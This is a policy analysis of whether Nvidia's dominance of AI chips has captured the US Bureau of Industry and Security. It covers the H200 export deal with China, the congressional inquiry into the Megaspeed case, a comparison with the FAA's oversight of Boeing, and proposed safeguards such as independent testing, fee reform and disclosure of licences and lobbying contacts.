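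The definition of capture doesn't fit this case very well. It describes an industry that steers a rule in its own favour, but here the government also used the rule to take money from the industry. Both can happen at once. In the lobbying model of Cowgill and colleagues, a firm gets a better policy by compensating officials with anything they value, which would include revenue for the Treasury. Nvidia paid the government for access, and the model's result is the same whichever side suggested the deal. But the government's willingness to charge counts against the simplest account, in which a powerful company tells weak officials what to do.

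The relationship could become closer still if the government buys shares in Nvidia. On 1 December 2026 Semafor reported that Trump had raised the idea, while he continued to defend Huang's reinstatement (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Serious About Nvidia Stake*, 2026). Trump told the New York Post that he had thought about it: "You know, maybe I should do it." EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026) reported that he had not yet taken the idea to Nvidia and that nobody had given a size, price or date. The government already owns part of Intel. In *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, Primack (2026) wrote that such arrangements depart from free-market capitalism, but that "that ship has long since sailed".

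The tariff earns the government money only when Nvidia sells certain chips to China, but a stake in the company would let it benefit from all of Nvidia's sales worldwide. If the government owned 10% of Nvidia and BIS were considering a control that would cut the company's profits by $10 billion a year, the government's share of the loss would be $1 billion a year, and the value of its shares would probably fall as well. The government would also stand to lose money from a location-verification duty or a rule that sent scarce chips to American buyers at a lower price.

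A government stake in Nvidia would be awkward for the company too, because Nvidia would struggle to refuse a large shareholder that also issues its export licences. AMD might have the most to worry about. To sell its chips in China, it would have to ask permission from a government that owned part of its main competitor, and disclose its customers and prices in the application.

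## Are a few firms easier to oversee, or does the regulator come to depend on them?

Kessler could find out which conditions Chinese buyers of the H200 would accept by asking one lawyer at Nvidia. With 500 chip exporters, he would have needed months of consultation. But AMD was the only other seller he could check the answer with.

### What is easier with five firms than with 500

Suppose an agency has ten inspectors who each work 1,600 hours a year, or 16,000 hours in all. If it regulates five firms, it can spend 3,200 hours on each, enough to assign two inspectors full-time. If it regulates 500, it can spend 32 hours on each, or four days of one inspector's time.

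The real gap is wider because inspectors have to learn how a company keeps its records before they can spot problems in them. If that takes 100 hours per company, learning five companies' systems would take 500 of the agency's 16,000 hours. Learning 500 companies' systems would take 50,000 hours, about three times what the agency has, so most firms would never get a proper inspection.

Officials can also change a concentrated industry's behaviour quickly. By Epoch AI's estimate, Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the AI computing capacity in use, so a change to its designs would eventually reach most new AI hardware. In April 2025 the government stopped H20 sales to China by telling one company it needed a licence.

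Misconduct is also harder to hide at a famous company. Reporters, investors, rivals and congressional staff all watch Nvidia. A 253-page transcript of an interview with its head was published, which would not have happened for the head of the 300th-largest exporter.

These advantages mostly concern sellers, but the harm that export controls aim to prevent happens after the sale. Suppose the five firms' chips end up in 2,000 data centres abroad. Ten inspectors could give each data centre eight hours a year, including travel, and the same would be true if 500 firms had sold the chips. Having few sellers makes it easier to audit sales records but no easier to find out who is using the chips.

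Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, so BIS could cover most of it by inspecting those five. But even thorough inspections of their data centres could miss cases like those of Super Micro, a server maker whose co-founder has been charged with smuggling, and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and little-known customer that has been investigated.

### How much can BIS check for itself?

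BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2024. Congress raised its budget from about $191 million in fiscal 2025 to about $235 million in fiscal 2026. Nvidia's revenue in the autumn of 2025 was about $57 billion a quarter, or roughly $235 million every nine hours. BIS handles tens of thousands of licence applications a year for goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts, and only some of its staff work on AI chips.

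BIS posts only about a dozen export control officers overseas, who visit foreign buyers to check that goods are where they should be. According to the Center for a New American Security, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia in 2025. The larger budget may have paid for more officers since then.

BIS therefore asks sellers to do much of the checking. Under the January 2026 rule, a company exporting H200s must list any remote users the buyer intends to serve who are based, or whose parent companies are based, in China, Iran, Russia or several other countries. It must also verify the buyer's physical security and its checks on its own customers, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Nvidia can't know most of this at first hand, so it has to ask its customers for the information it gives BIS.

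Nvidia seems to have done little checking after delivery. Evans reports that Teter told the House committees he knew of no Nvidia checks inside China on where its H200s had ended up. So few had shipped that this may not have mattered much yet.

Teter's attitude to the risk is more worrying, if the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority describes it fairly. According to the committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Chinese customers had asked Nvidia to sell through two go-betweens, Maginfra and New Matrix. When committee members raised reports that these might be smuggling fronts, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. Preventing it matters a great deal to the purpose of the controls, because a chip that BIS approved for Alibaba could end up in a Chinese military laboratory.

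Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeatedly said he wasn't familiar with the military uses of Nvidia's technology and would defer to the government on them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). This is partly reasonable, because a chip company has no intelligence service and officials may know things about a buyer that they can't share. But BIS was relying on Nvidia to know its customers, while Huang was relying on the government to know which customers were dangerous. A buyer that hid its ownership well enough to satisfy Nvidia might never face another check.

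### Would officials go easy on a future employer?

An official who hopes to work for an industry may be reluctant to anger it. At BIS, some of the best-known job moves have been to and from law firms rather than chipmakers. Kevin Wolf, who ran export licensing under President Obama, later became a partner at Akin Gump, and Kessler was a partner at WilmerHale before he took over BIS. Both firms advise companies on export controls. Neither career suggests anything improper, since few people outside BIS and such firms understand this area of law.

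Federal law permanently bars former officials from lobbying the government for someone else over a specific case, such as a licence application, if they worked on it personally and substantially. The most senior officials must also wait at least a year before they lobby their old agency about anything. But the permanent ban generally doesn't cover broad rules. An official who wrote a performance threshold for chips could advise a chipmaker about it immediately after leaving office, as long as somebody else did the lobbying.

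Kwak could count the financial regulators who had become lobbyists, but for BIS, a few individual careers are too little evidence to show whether hopes of a later job affect its decisions. The industry's small size could weaken or strengthen that incentive. Two chip designers can't hire many former officials, but anyone at BIS who wanted to join the industry would know which firms to avoid offending.

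### Could the government afford to punish Nvidia?

BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale or issue a denial order, which bars the company from exporting. In 2023 it fined Seagate $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei without licences. It also imposed a five-year denial order but suspended it on condition that Seagate paid the fine and obeyed the rules. If BIS had enforced the order, Seagate's customers could have turned to two other large makers of hard drives.

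A full denial order against Nvidia would hurt far more people. It would cut off buyers in allied countries, and it might also stop production for American customers, because Nvidia has to send its designs to TSMC in Taiwan. AMD and Google couldn't quickly replace two-thirds of the world's supply, since they rely on TSMC too. BIS would be very unlikely to issue such an order, and Nvidia's lawyers presumably know that.

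The government has milder penalties, though. BIS can impose a fine without stopping shipments, or refuse particular licences. Prosecutors can charge individual executives, as they did in the Super Micro case. Nvidia's size protects it from the harshest penalty, but a fine of several billion dollars would not cause a chip shortage.

### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed bought large quantities of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites news reports that one of its executives, Alice Huang, helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. At the H100's release price, $12 billion would buy about 350,000 chips, though the deals probably also covered servers and newer, more expensive models.

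By early December 2026, neither the American nor the Singaporean investigation had publicly found that Megaspeed had diverted chips.

Whether any law was broken depends partly on who owns Megaspeed. Before November 2026, a genuinely independent company in Singapore could generally buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company needed a licence for the same chips, even if it served the same customers. The non-enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule had left some doubt about this requirement until BIS confirmed it in guidance on 31 May 2026, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026).

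In October 2025, an Nvidia spokesman publicly defended Megaspeed, a customer, saying that Nvidia's inquiry had found no reason to believe the chips had been diverted and that its staff had visited several Megaspeed sites. But Teter, Nvidia's lawyer, testified that in the same month he directed the company to block sales to Megaspeed. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can stop selling as a precaution without having found wrongdoing. Still, anyone who relied on the public statement would have been less worried than Teter apparently was.

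Huang told the committees little about the account. By the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of his interview, he did not recall or know:

- how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or how much revenue it had earned from them
- whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries
- what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed or Alice Huang
- why Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

He said he had thought Megaspeed had "good operations". The head of a company with thousands of customers can't know every account in detail, but if the $12 billion figure is roughly right, Megaspeed was a very large customer.

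Huang testified repeatedly that Teter was responsible for export compliance, checking customers and dealing with the government. Mast, the chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had identified Teter as the executive with whom "the buck stops", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*.

Teter and Jensen Huang disagreed about when Huang learned of the block. Teter said he told Huang "right away" and that Huang accepted it, whereas Huang said he didn't know until "quite a bit later" (Inquisitr, *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed*, 2026). Both testified under oath, and their accounts are hard to reconcile. In his opening statement, Jensen Huang denied sharing confidential information with Alice Huang (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door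 congressional hearing*, 2026).

### What Nvidia's access to BIS achieved

Nvidia also contacted BIS about the Megaspeed investigation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee recounts the events from Teter's testimony. In 2025 Jensen Huang and two other Nvidia executives met Alice Huang and a lawyer for Megaspeed and discussed Singapore's investigation of her. Teter heard about the meeting by email and understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, then called Kessler about what he called a "strange issue". Kessler directed him to the responsible enforcement officials.

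When Teter asked those officials about the case, they replied that it would be "highly unusual" to give out information on an ongoing investigation. The committee's summary doesn't show whether they gave him any.

A smaller exporter's lawyer would probably have struggled to reach the head of BIS, so Nvidia's size evidently gave it access. But the enforcement staff replied as an independent agency should. The call may also have been innocent, because a seller that hears a customer is under investigation ought to find out whether to stop supplying it. When asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said that one "must consider the possibility". He was voicing a suspicion, and he also admitted to "personal feelings" about Huang's reinstatement.

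House Democrats have asked for records that might show whether officials mishandled the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The most useful records would show what investigators planned before Teter called and what they did afterwards.

Concentration helped once Nvidia had decided to act. Because Megaspeed relied heavily on one designer's chips, one executive could order a block, and two congressional committees could later ask him about it. With 50 suppliers, Megaspeed could have replaced any that turned it away. But the block may have been incomplete, since Teter indicated that Nvidia might not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about it. Megaspeed might then have been able to buy the same chips inside another company's machines.

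The case also shows how much depends on one company's judgement. Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated it as a sign of smuggling if the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips could not be confirmed. Nvidia sells millions of chips, and an operator can lose track of 50 for innocent reasons. But a smuggler who took 50 chips from each of 100 data centres would have 5,000. BIS might have set a stricter standard, but to apply it, BIS would have needed to know that the chips were missing.

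### Do companies win through public comments?

Wagner feared that companies would overwhelm regulators with information. Sarah Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington examined part of this worry for AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, published in November 2026. They collected 40 dockets from ten federal agencies. A docket is a file of public comments on a proposed rule or a request for information. After removing duplicates and comments under two pages long, they had 2,664 left. They used AI models to find the sources each comment cited and sort them into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

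Businesses wrote more of these comments than any other group, but supplied less evidence than every group except private individuals. In comments of equal length, trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses.

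The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as food companies had done in an earlier public health study, but found no reliable difference between businesses and other groups. Just 38 of the 779 commenters made 55% of the self-citations, and only ten of those 38 were businesses.

These results count against one form of capture, in which companies win because their public comments contain far more evidence than everyone else's. Submissions from universities and campaign groups gave officials more sources to follow up than the companies' submissions did.

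The study is a less complete test of Wagner's worry about volume, because comparing comments of equal length can't show whether companies write longer ones. Tran and colleagues also measured citations, which point to material that anyone can look up. But BIS depends on Nvidia for facts that no university could cite a source for, such as how many H200s the company has sold or which conditions Tencent would agree to.

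A study of public comments also cannot measure private influence. Teter passed on Chinese buyers' objections in a government call and filed no comment, so no university or rival company could answer him. A company with such access has less reason to put its best evidence in a public file, where critics can attack it. Businesses may therefore cite little evidence in their comments because they have little, or because they give it to officials elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, and they could not test whether any comment changed a rule. BIS can also issue chip rules without asking for comments first, which leaves private contact as the main way to influence a draft.

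### The Boeing comparison

The best-known example of a regulator that relied too heavily on a firm is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its oversight of Boeing. The FAA has long let employees of aircraft makers approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing pays its own delegates, but they have to apply the FAA's rules. The FAA delegates this work because it could never hire enough engineers to check every component, and safety improved steadily for decades while the system was in place.

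Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

The official inquiries found that the FAA had kept little of the certification work for itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, reported in 2019 that an FAA office of about 45 people, roughly two dozen of them engineers, oversaw about 1,500 Boeing delegates. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the House Transportation Committee, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

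The FAA also failed on a decision it hadn't delegated. Its own staff decided what pilots needed to learn about the aircraft, but they didn't know the full extent to which Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff. This is information capture, in which an agency can keep a decision for itself and still get it wrong because the company controls the facts.

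Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve individual delegates and review certain critical design features itself before delegating further work on them. Managers who interfere with a delegate's work can face penalties. The FAA had already stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and it returned part of that authority only in September 2025.

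In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 a month. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. Airlines had few alternatives, because Airbus's competing jets were sold out for years. The FAA could still punish Boeing because it chose a penalty that slowed deliveries without stopping them. BIS could similarly penalize Nvidia by limiting its sales to a risky region.

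BIS has not formally appointed anyone at Nvidia to act for it, which in one respect makes Nvidia's role harder to control. Boeing's delegates have legal duties to the FAA, which can remove them, but when Kessler asked Teter to gather the buyers' views, Teter's professional duty was to Nvidia.

The incentives are also worse for chips. Boeing and its customers both want safe aircraft, because a crash kills passengers and costs Boeing billions of dollars. Nvidia is paid for a chip whether or not somebody later smuggles it, and the smuggler's customer benefits from the diversion. A diverted chip also leaves no wreckage for investigators to examine. Foreign regulators grounded the MAX before the FAA did, but no foreign agency has the same reason to watch for mistakes in American chip licences.

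BIS has an easier technical job, though. Judging whether flight-control software is safe takes years of specialist work, while checking that 10,000 chips are in the right building mostly takes people, travel and access to serial numbers. Doing more of its own checking would cost BIS far less than it would cost the FAA.

### Can the government still act against Nvidia's wishes?

The two House committees questioned Huang and Teter even though the White House had taken an interest in their testimony. Sean Hayes, a deputy White House counsel, advised Huang's lawyers, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's legal team received White House ‘guidance’ before Congressional testimony* (2026). The News International's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang received White House guidance ahead of congressional testimony* (2026) reports that the lawyers handed over the emails after committee members asked about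 the guidance.

The White House and the Justice Department both denied telling Huang to claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some conversations confidential (CNN, cited in Edwards, 2026, *Trump leaves Nvidia CEO twisting in legal jeopardy with sudden rug pull*). Whatever the guidance was for, it didn't stop Huang from describing how he and the president had settled on a revenue share. The committees then published the transcripts. Both chairmen belong to the president's party, which makes it harder to dismiss the inquiry as partisan.

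The two chairmen, Mast and Moolenaar, have not reached firm conclusions so far. They said after Teter's interview that there were "real questions" about whether Nvidia had maintained basic compliance systems and whether Huang had the company take improper actions for Megaspeed. A congressional committee can embarrass a company, demand documents and draft laws, but it can't fine anyone for an illegal export. The Justice Department can prosecute, and it has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, which doesn't mean it suspects the company of a crime.

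The government also tightened the rules during the inquiry. On 15 November 2026 it issued a 132-page rule, effective four days later, to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip controls. Johnson reports that the rule also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with pending or ongoing sales had 90 days to get the licences. BIS didn't have to wait for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act because it controlled chip shipments rather than the rental of computing power.

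The rule is hard to reconcile with a captured government. Nvidia had long argued for broad access to American computing, yet the rule imposed a licence requirement on some of its fastest-growing markets. The large cloud companies also had a lot to lose because they were investing heavily in Southeast Asia.

It is less reassuring about BIS itself. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually credit their rules to other bodies. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was already frustrated with Commerce over Megaspeed, so the wording may reflect a quarrel within the administration. The wording also suggests that officials who dealt less often with Nvidia were more willing to restrict its sales, though they may simply have had different views about China.

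The timing raises a further doubt, because Huang had resigned only days earlier and the reports about Alice Huang had made Nvidia an easy target. The 132-page rule was probably in preparation before then, but the scandal may have helped its supporters get it issued. The government's control is weak if it can restrict Nvidia only when the company is in disgrace. The H20 ban of April 2025 is better evidence of independence in this respect, because officials imposed it when Nvidia was in no particular trouble.

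BIS also depends on companies to make the new rule work. Exporters and data centres must do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in China or another embargoed country. If a company like Megaspeed conceals its real owner, Nvidia has to find out and then tell BIS. Four of the five newly restricted countries are in Southeast Asia, which BIS was covering with a single officer in 2025.

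## Which safeguards would make the regulator less dependent?

The November 2026 rule leaves exporters to find out who owns their customers, because BIS has too few people to do it. A larger staff would help with that, but it wouldn't stop a president from bargaining over a licence or let outsiders see what a company had asked for. Those problems need other remedies, some of which conflict.

### Experts who don't work for the companies

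When the Semiconductor Industry Association called chip tracking "potentially infeasible", few legislators could judge whether it was right. A government laboratory could have settled much of the question by experiment, giving them a measurement to check the claim against. For example, it could have put 100 chips at known distances from a server, sent each a timing request every hour for a month, and reported how often the reply came fast enough to rule out the chip being in China.

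BIS could consult experts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also part of the Commerce Department, or at the Energy Department's laboratories, which run supercomputers built from Nvidia and AMD chips. BIS also wants more experts of its own. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked Congress for 38 positions and $11.7 million, about the release price of 340 Nvidia H100 chips, to add engineers and other technical specialists.

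Research on American banks suggests that resources affect how strict a regulator is. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many of the same banks, and *Inconsistent Regulators* found that the state supervisors were more lenient. The study traced this leniency to state agencies' staff and money, and to how much each regulator cared about the local economy. The more lenient states had more bank failures. More engineers would help BIS only with its resources. An official who badly wants American chipmakers to prosper may go easy on them however good the technical advice is.

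Private laboratories could do some of the testing, and the January 2026 rule already requires an independent one to test chips bound for China. But interviewees told Wei and colleagues that AI auditors can be captured much as government bodies can. Who pays the tester also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment there in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had their work rechecked by others. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. BIS could likewise assign the laboratory and pay it from a fund that all exporters contribute to.

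A laboratory would still need Nvidia's help to test features that depend on secret keys inside the chip. BIS can compel some of that help, because the Export Control Reform Act lets it demand records and other information from anyone the Act covers.

### Money that doesn't depend on approvals

The US patent office is an example of an agency that earns money by approving applications. Fees have funded it almost entirely since 1991. Frakes and Wasserman (2013), in *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?*, explain that examination fees covered less than a third of the cost of examination. The office made up the difference largely with fees that it collects only if it grants the patent.

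Frakes and Wasserman compared the patent office's decisions before and after the change. They found that the office came to favour the patents that earned it the most money: those in fields where owners usually pay to renew, and those from large companies, which paid twice as much in fees as small ones. The bias was more likely when the office was short of money.

BIS has no such incentive at present. Congress banned licence fees in the section of the U.S. Code headed *Licensing*, and the 25% tariff on H200s goes to the Treasury. The ban also rules out a fee that covers the cost of a review whatever the decision. Wasserman proposed to the Senate that the patent office charge what an examination costs, which would reduce its need for income from granting patents. Similarly, if reviewing a chip licence and visiting the buyer cost $150,000, Nvidia could pay that amount whether BIS approved or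 refused the sale. But BIS would still need companies to keep applying, and with only two main applicants, it would lose much of its fee income if one stopped.

Money from Congress avoids this problem but is erratic. For fiscal 2026, BIS asked for a 59% increase and a Senate committee proposed 10.5%, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). BIS got about 23%. A House bill for fiscal 2027 would nearly double its budget to $450 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. BIS has added to the uncertainty. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the bureau planned its staffing one year at a time and had no long-term plan.

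An engineer thinking of leaving a chip company for BIS would want to know that the job will exist in three years. Congress could offer that assurance by funding BIS for several years at once, though it would lose some of its yearly control over an agency it has good reason to watch.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Kessler testified that BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, more than its budget for that year. An agency that kept its fines would have a reason to be strict, but it would also depend on companies breaking the law. Its income would be erratic too, since a single settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials was worth $252 million. Fines now go to the Treasury,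 which is probably the best place for them.

### Fixed limits or case-by-case judgement?

The law let officials decide whether to allow H200 exports, so President Trump could ask Jensen Huang what share of the sales revenue Nvidia would pay the government. If a statute had required the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to block exports of every chip of that class, the two men could not have made a deal unless Congress changed the law.

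The drawback of a fixed limit is that designers can build chips that fall just under it. The October 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia cut the A100's link speed to 400 and sold the chip in China as the A800. A year later, BIS dropped the link test and set new limits on processing performance, which were lower for chips with more performance per unit of area. For a chip as dense as Nvidia's H20, the limit was 2,400 units, and the H20 scored about 2,370.

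The H20 was still useful because it could read from its memory faster than an H100. Running a trained model often depends more on memory speed than on calculation speed, and the rule measured calculation speed. The AI OVERWATCH Act would add limits on memory speed, which Khawam thinks may cover the H20. A chip designer would then look for something else that the law doesn't measure.

Officials with discretion can respond faster, as they did when they stopped the H20, but they can also change their minds within three months.

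Fixed limits also go out of date. If Chinese companies could make an equally good chip in large numbers, a ban on the American one would reduce American sales and deny China little. Khawam warns that legislative inertia can keep a ban in place after the reasons for it have gone. Something like this happened with satellites. In the defence bill for fiscal 1999, Congress put commercial satellites under the stricter rules for weapons because it feared that China was acquiring American technology. It did not let the president loosen those rules until the bill for fiscal 2013. By then a European manufacturer had been selling satellites advertised as free of the controlled American parts.

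The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that Khawam describes combines fixed thresholds with limited discretion to change them. The thresholds would stay fixed until two years after the administration had sent Congress its AI strategy. Commerce could then change them, but only with other departments' approval, 30 days' consultation with Congress, and a finding that the change would not harm national security. Khawam would prefer to have Congress review sales of the most advanced chips too, instead of banning them, because a review procedure would go out of date more slowly than a numerical threshold. But this would bring back the bargaining that the ban is meant to end.

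Capping the total computing power a buyer can purchase, instead of the speed of each chip, would reduce the reward for designing around the rule. Suppose the cap were 100 million units of processing performance a year. That would cover about 6,300 chips as fast as the H100, or about twice as many chips half as fast, so Nvidia would gain little by slowing its chips down. The law would still need a good measure of performance, and BIS would have to count the chips.

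### Opening the licence files

Under a confidentiality clause in the section of the U.S. Code headed *Enforcement*, BIS must withhold licence applications, licences and its licensing decisions from the public unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. In Congress, the chairman or the senior minority member of a responsible committee can demand the files. But neither the committee nor its members may publish anything submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

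Representative Brian Mast relied on the Act when he published the Nvidia and AMD records in November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced that its chairman was exercising "his authorities" and did not mention a vote. If the members never made the required finding, the legal case for the release is weak, at least for the records of what the companies had asked to sell. The approvals are easier to defend because BIS wrote them and nobody had submitted them in confidence.

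The release gave critics figures they could use to challenge the policy. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) quotes one critic, Chris McGuire, questioning whether Commerce had conducted any serious security review. McGuire also spoke of chips "sent to China", although very few had been delivered. A permanent public register should therefore list deliveries as well as approvals.

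Companies have a reasonable case for secrecy. According to the opinion on Justia in *Lessner v. Commerce*, a dispute under an earlier export law, the department argued that it had promised confidentiality to get the information. It also argued that the names of licence holders, combined with other facts, could reveal competitively significant information. A company that expects its rivals to read its application may also tell BIS less.

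Publishing only totals, as agencies often do to protect confidential figures, doesn't work with two sellers. If BIS announced that it had approved 880,000 chips and AMD knew that 300,000 were its own, AMD could subtract to get Nvidia's figure. Delay would protect the companies better. BIS could publish the buyer, quantity, conditions and decision after a year, and leave out the price. By then the figures would be less useful to a competitor but still useful to anyone checking whether BIS had been lenient.

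Congress took a smaller step with the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which requires a yearly report to two committees. The report must give the applicant, buyer, value and decision for each export license application, along with the results of inspections. The public may see only aggregate statistics. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* notes that the committees could already request all of this. The requirement still helps somewhat, because the committees no longer have to know what to ask for.

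However, the law has a large gap because it covers only buyers on two of the Commerce Department's restricted lists. Tencent and Alibaba are on the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies, but that listing alone would not put their licences in the report.

### Recording meetings and calls

A licence register would show what BIS decided but not who had talked to it beforehand, so officials would also have to log their contacts with companies. Outsiders would learn almost nothing from an entry that read only "Nvidia, export controls". A useful log would give the date, the people involved, the rule or licence they discussed, and what the company asked for.

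The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, already has a similar system. In most of its rulemakings, a company that argues its case to officials in private must write and file a summary for the public record, usually within two business days. Its rivals can then respond. For chip licences, BIS could publish the summary of a policy discussion immediately and withhold details of a particular buyer until it released the licence.

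European experience suggests that disclosing officials' meetings with industry may have only a modest effect. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023 were with industry. The Commission's published records reveal this imbalance, but publishing them evidently didn't prevent it. One interviewee thought that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would be only slightly effective, and most interviewees doubted that transparency was enough.

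Officials might also take fewer calls, including useful ones. If only BIS kept a log, companies would turn more to the White House, where they have already settled the largest questions.

### Telling Congress before the sale

The president must already give two committees advance notice of changes to the export regulations, with an explanation, but this duty doesn't cover individual licences. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require 30 days' notice of licences for H200-class chips.

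In arms sales, the informal bargaining matters more than the formal notice. As Khawam describes it, the State Department tells the committees about a proposed sale in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days before the notice. Committee staff ask about the buyer and the reasons for the sale. If a senior member objects, the department generally holds off until it has settled the matter with that member.

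The law does not require the department to wait. In February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a hold. Khawam doubts that informal cooperation would develop over chips while the administration opposes the whole idea of the bill.

BIS approved 21 applications for H200-class chips between December 2025 and May 2026, less than one a week. With so few exporters, committee staff could read each application, which they couldn't do for the tens of thousands of other licence applications BIS handles each year. Their review would delay each sale by a month and give companies another set of people to lobby.

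### Waiting periods for departing officials

The most senior BIS officials must already wait at least a year before lobbying their old colleagues. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) found good evidence that such limits affect behaviour, using payroll records on 22 million federal employees. Some federal restrictions apply only above a certain salary, and an unusual number of employees earned just under it, apparently to protect their chances of a job in industry. The pattern was concentrated in agencies with broad regulatory powers.

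ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) estimates that tighter limits on officials leaving for industry jobs would barely deter talented people from joining the government, which is the usual worry about such limits. Drexel LeBow's *Closing Revolving Door* reports that tightening the limits would shrink the supply of public-sector workers by 0.14%, and that abolishing them would make regulators almost 3% more lenient.

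Other studies are less encouraging. *Inconsistent Regulators* found no sign that state bank supervisors were lenient because they hoped for industry jobs. And when American states restricted the jobs utility regulators could take after leaving office, electricity prices barely changed.

If BIS did lengthen the wait, some evidence would support making it two years. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that companies were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a former regulator who had left within the previous two years. The study attributes this to the former regulators' knowledge. Such knowledge can help a chipmaker even if the former official never lobbies, so the ban would have to cover private advice, including advice given through a law firm.

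CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues for setting limits according to the agency and the new job, which makes sense for BIS. The 0.14% estimate is an average across the public sector, but a chip engineer has far fewer possible employers than an accountant, so a two-year ban on working for chip and cloud companies might put off the experts BIS needs. BIS could limit the ban to people who decide licences or set thresholds, and pay them during it. At $180,000 a year, two years' pay for ten people would cost $3.6 million.

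### Paying for someone to argue the other side

People outside the government who oppose a chip sale have no formal role in the licensing process. Wei and colleagues recommend giving groups outside industry more access, and one of their interviewees thought the period before officials draft anything was potentially the most important. Advocacy groups could use that access better if they could afford to hire engineers.

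For decades, California has let consumer groups recover their costs when they contribute substantially to a decision on electricity or telephone rates. The utilities pay these costs and pass them on to customers. A similar program for chip rules could pay for a group to test a company's claim about feasibility or measure how long American buyers wait for chips.

Licence applications are secret, which makes it harder for advocacy groups to argue against individual ones. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has a similar problem because it normally hears only from the government. Since 2015, it has been able to appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to argue a different view. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could appoint a cleared advocate to read each large chip application and argue for refusing it or adding conditions.

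This safeguard could also introduce bias, because a government that wanted more sales could appoint a timid advocate or fund groups that agreed with it. Giving the advocate a fixed term and having someone outside Commerce make the appointment would help. Advocacy groups also have their own donors and causes, so they aren't neutral just because they have no sales at stake.

### One application under two procedures

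Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 20,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company. BIS's draft conditions would require the buyer to name its remote customers, and the buyer tells Nvidia it won't.

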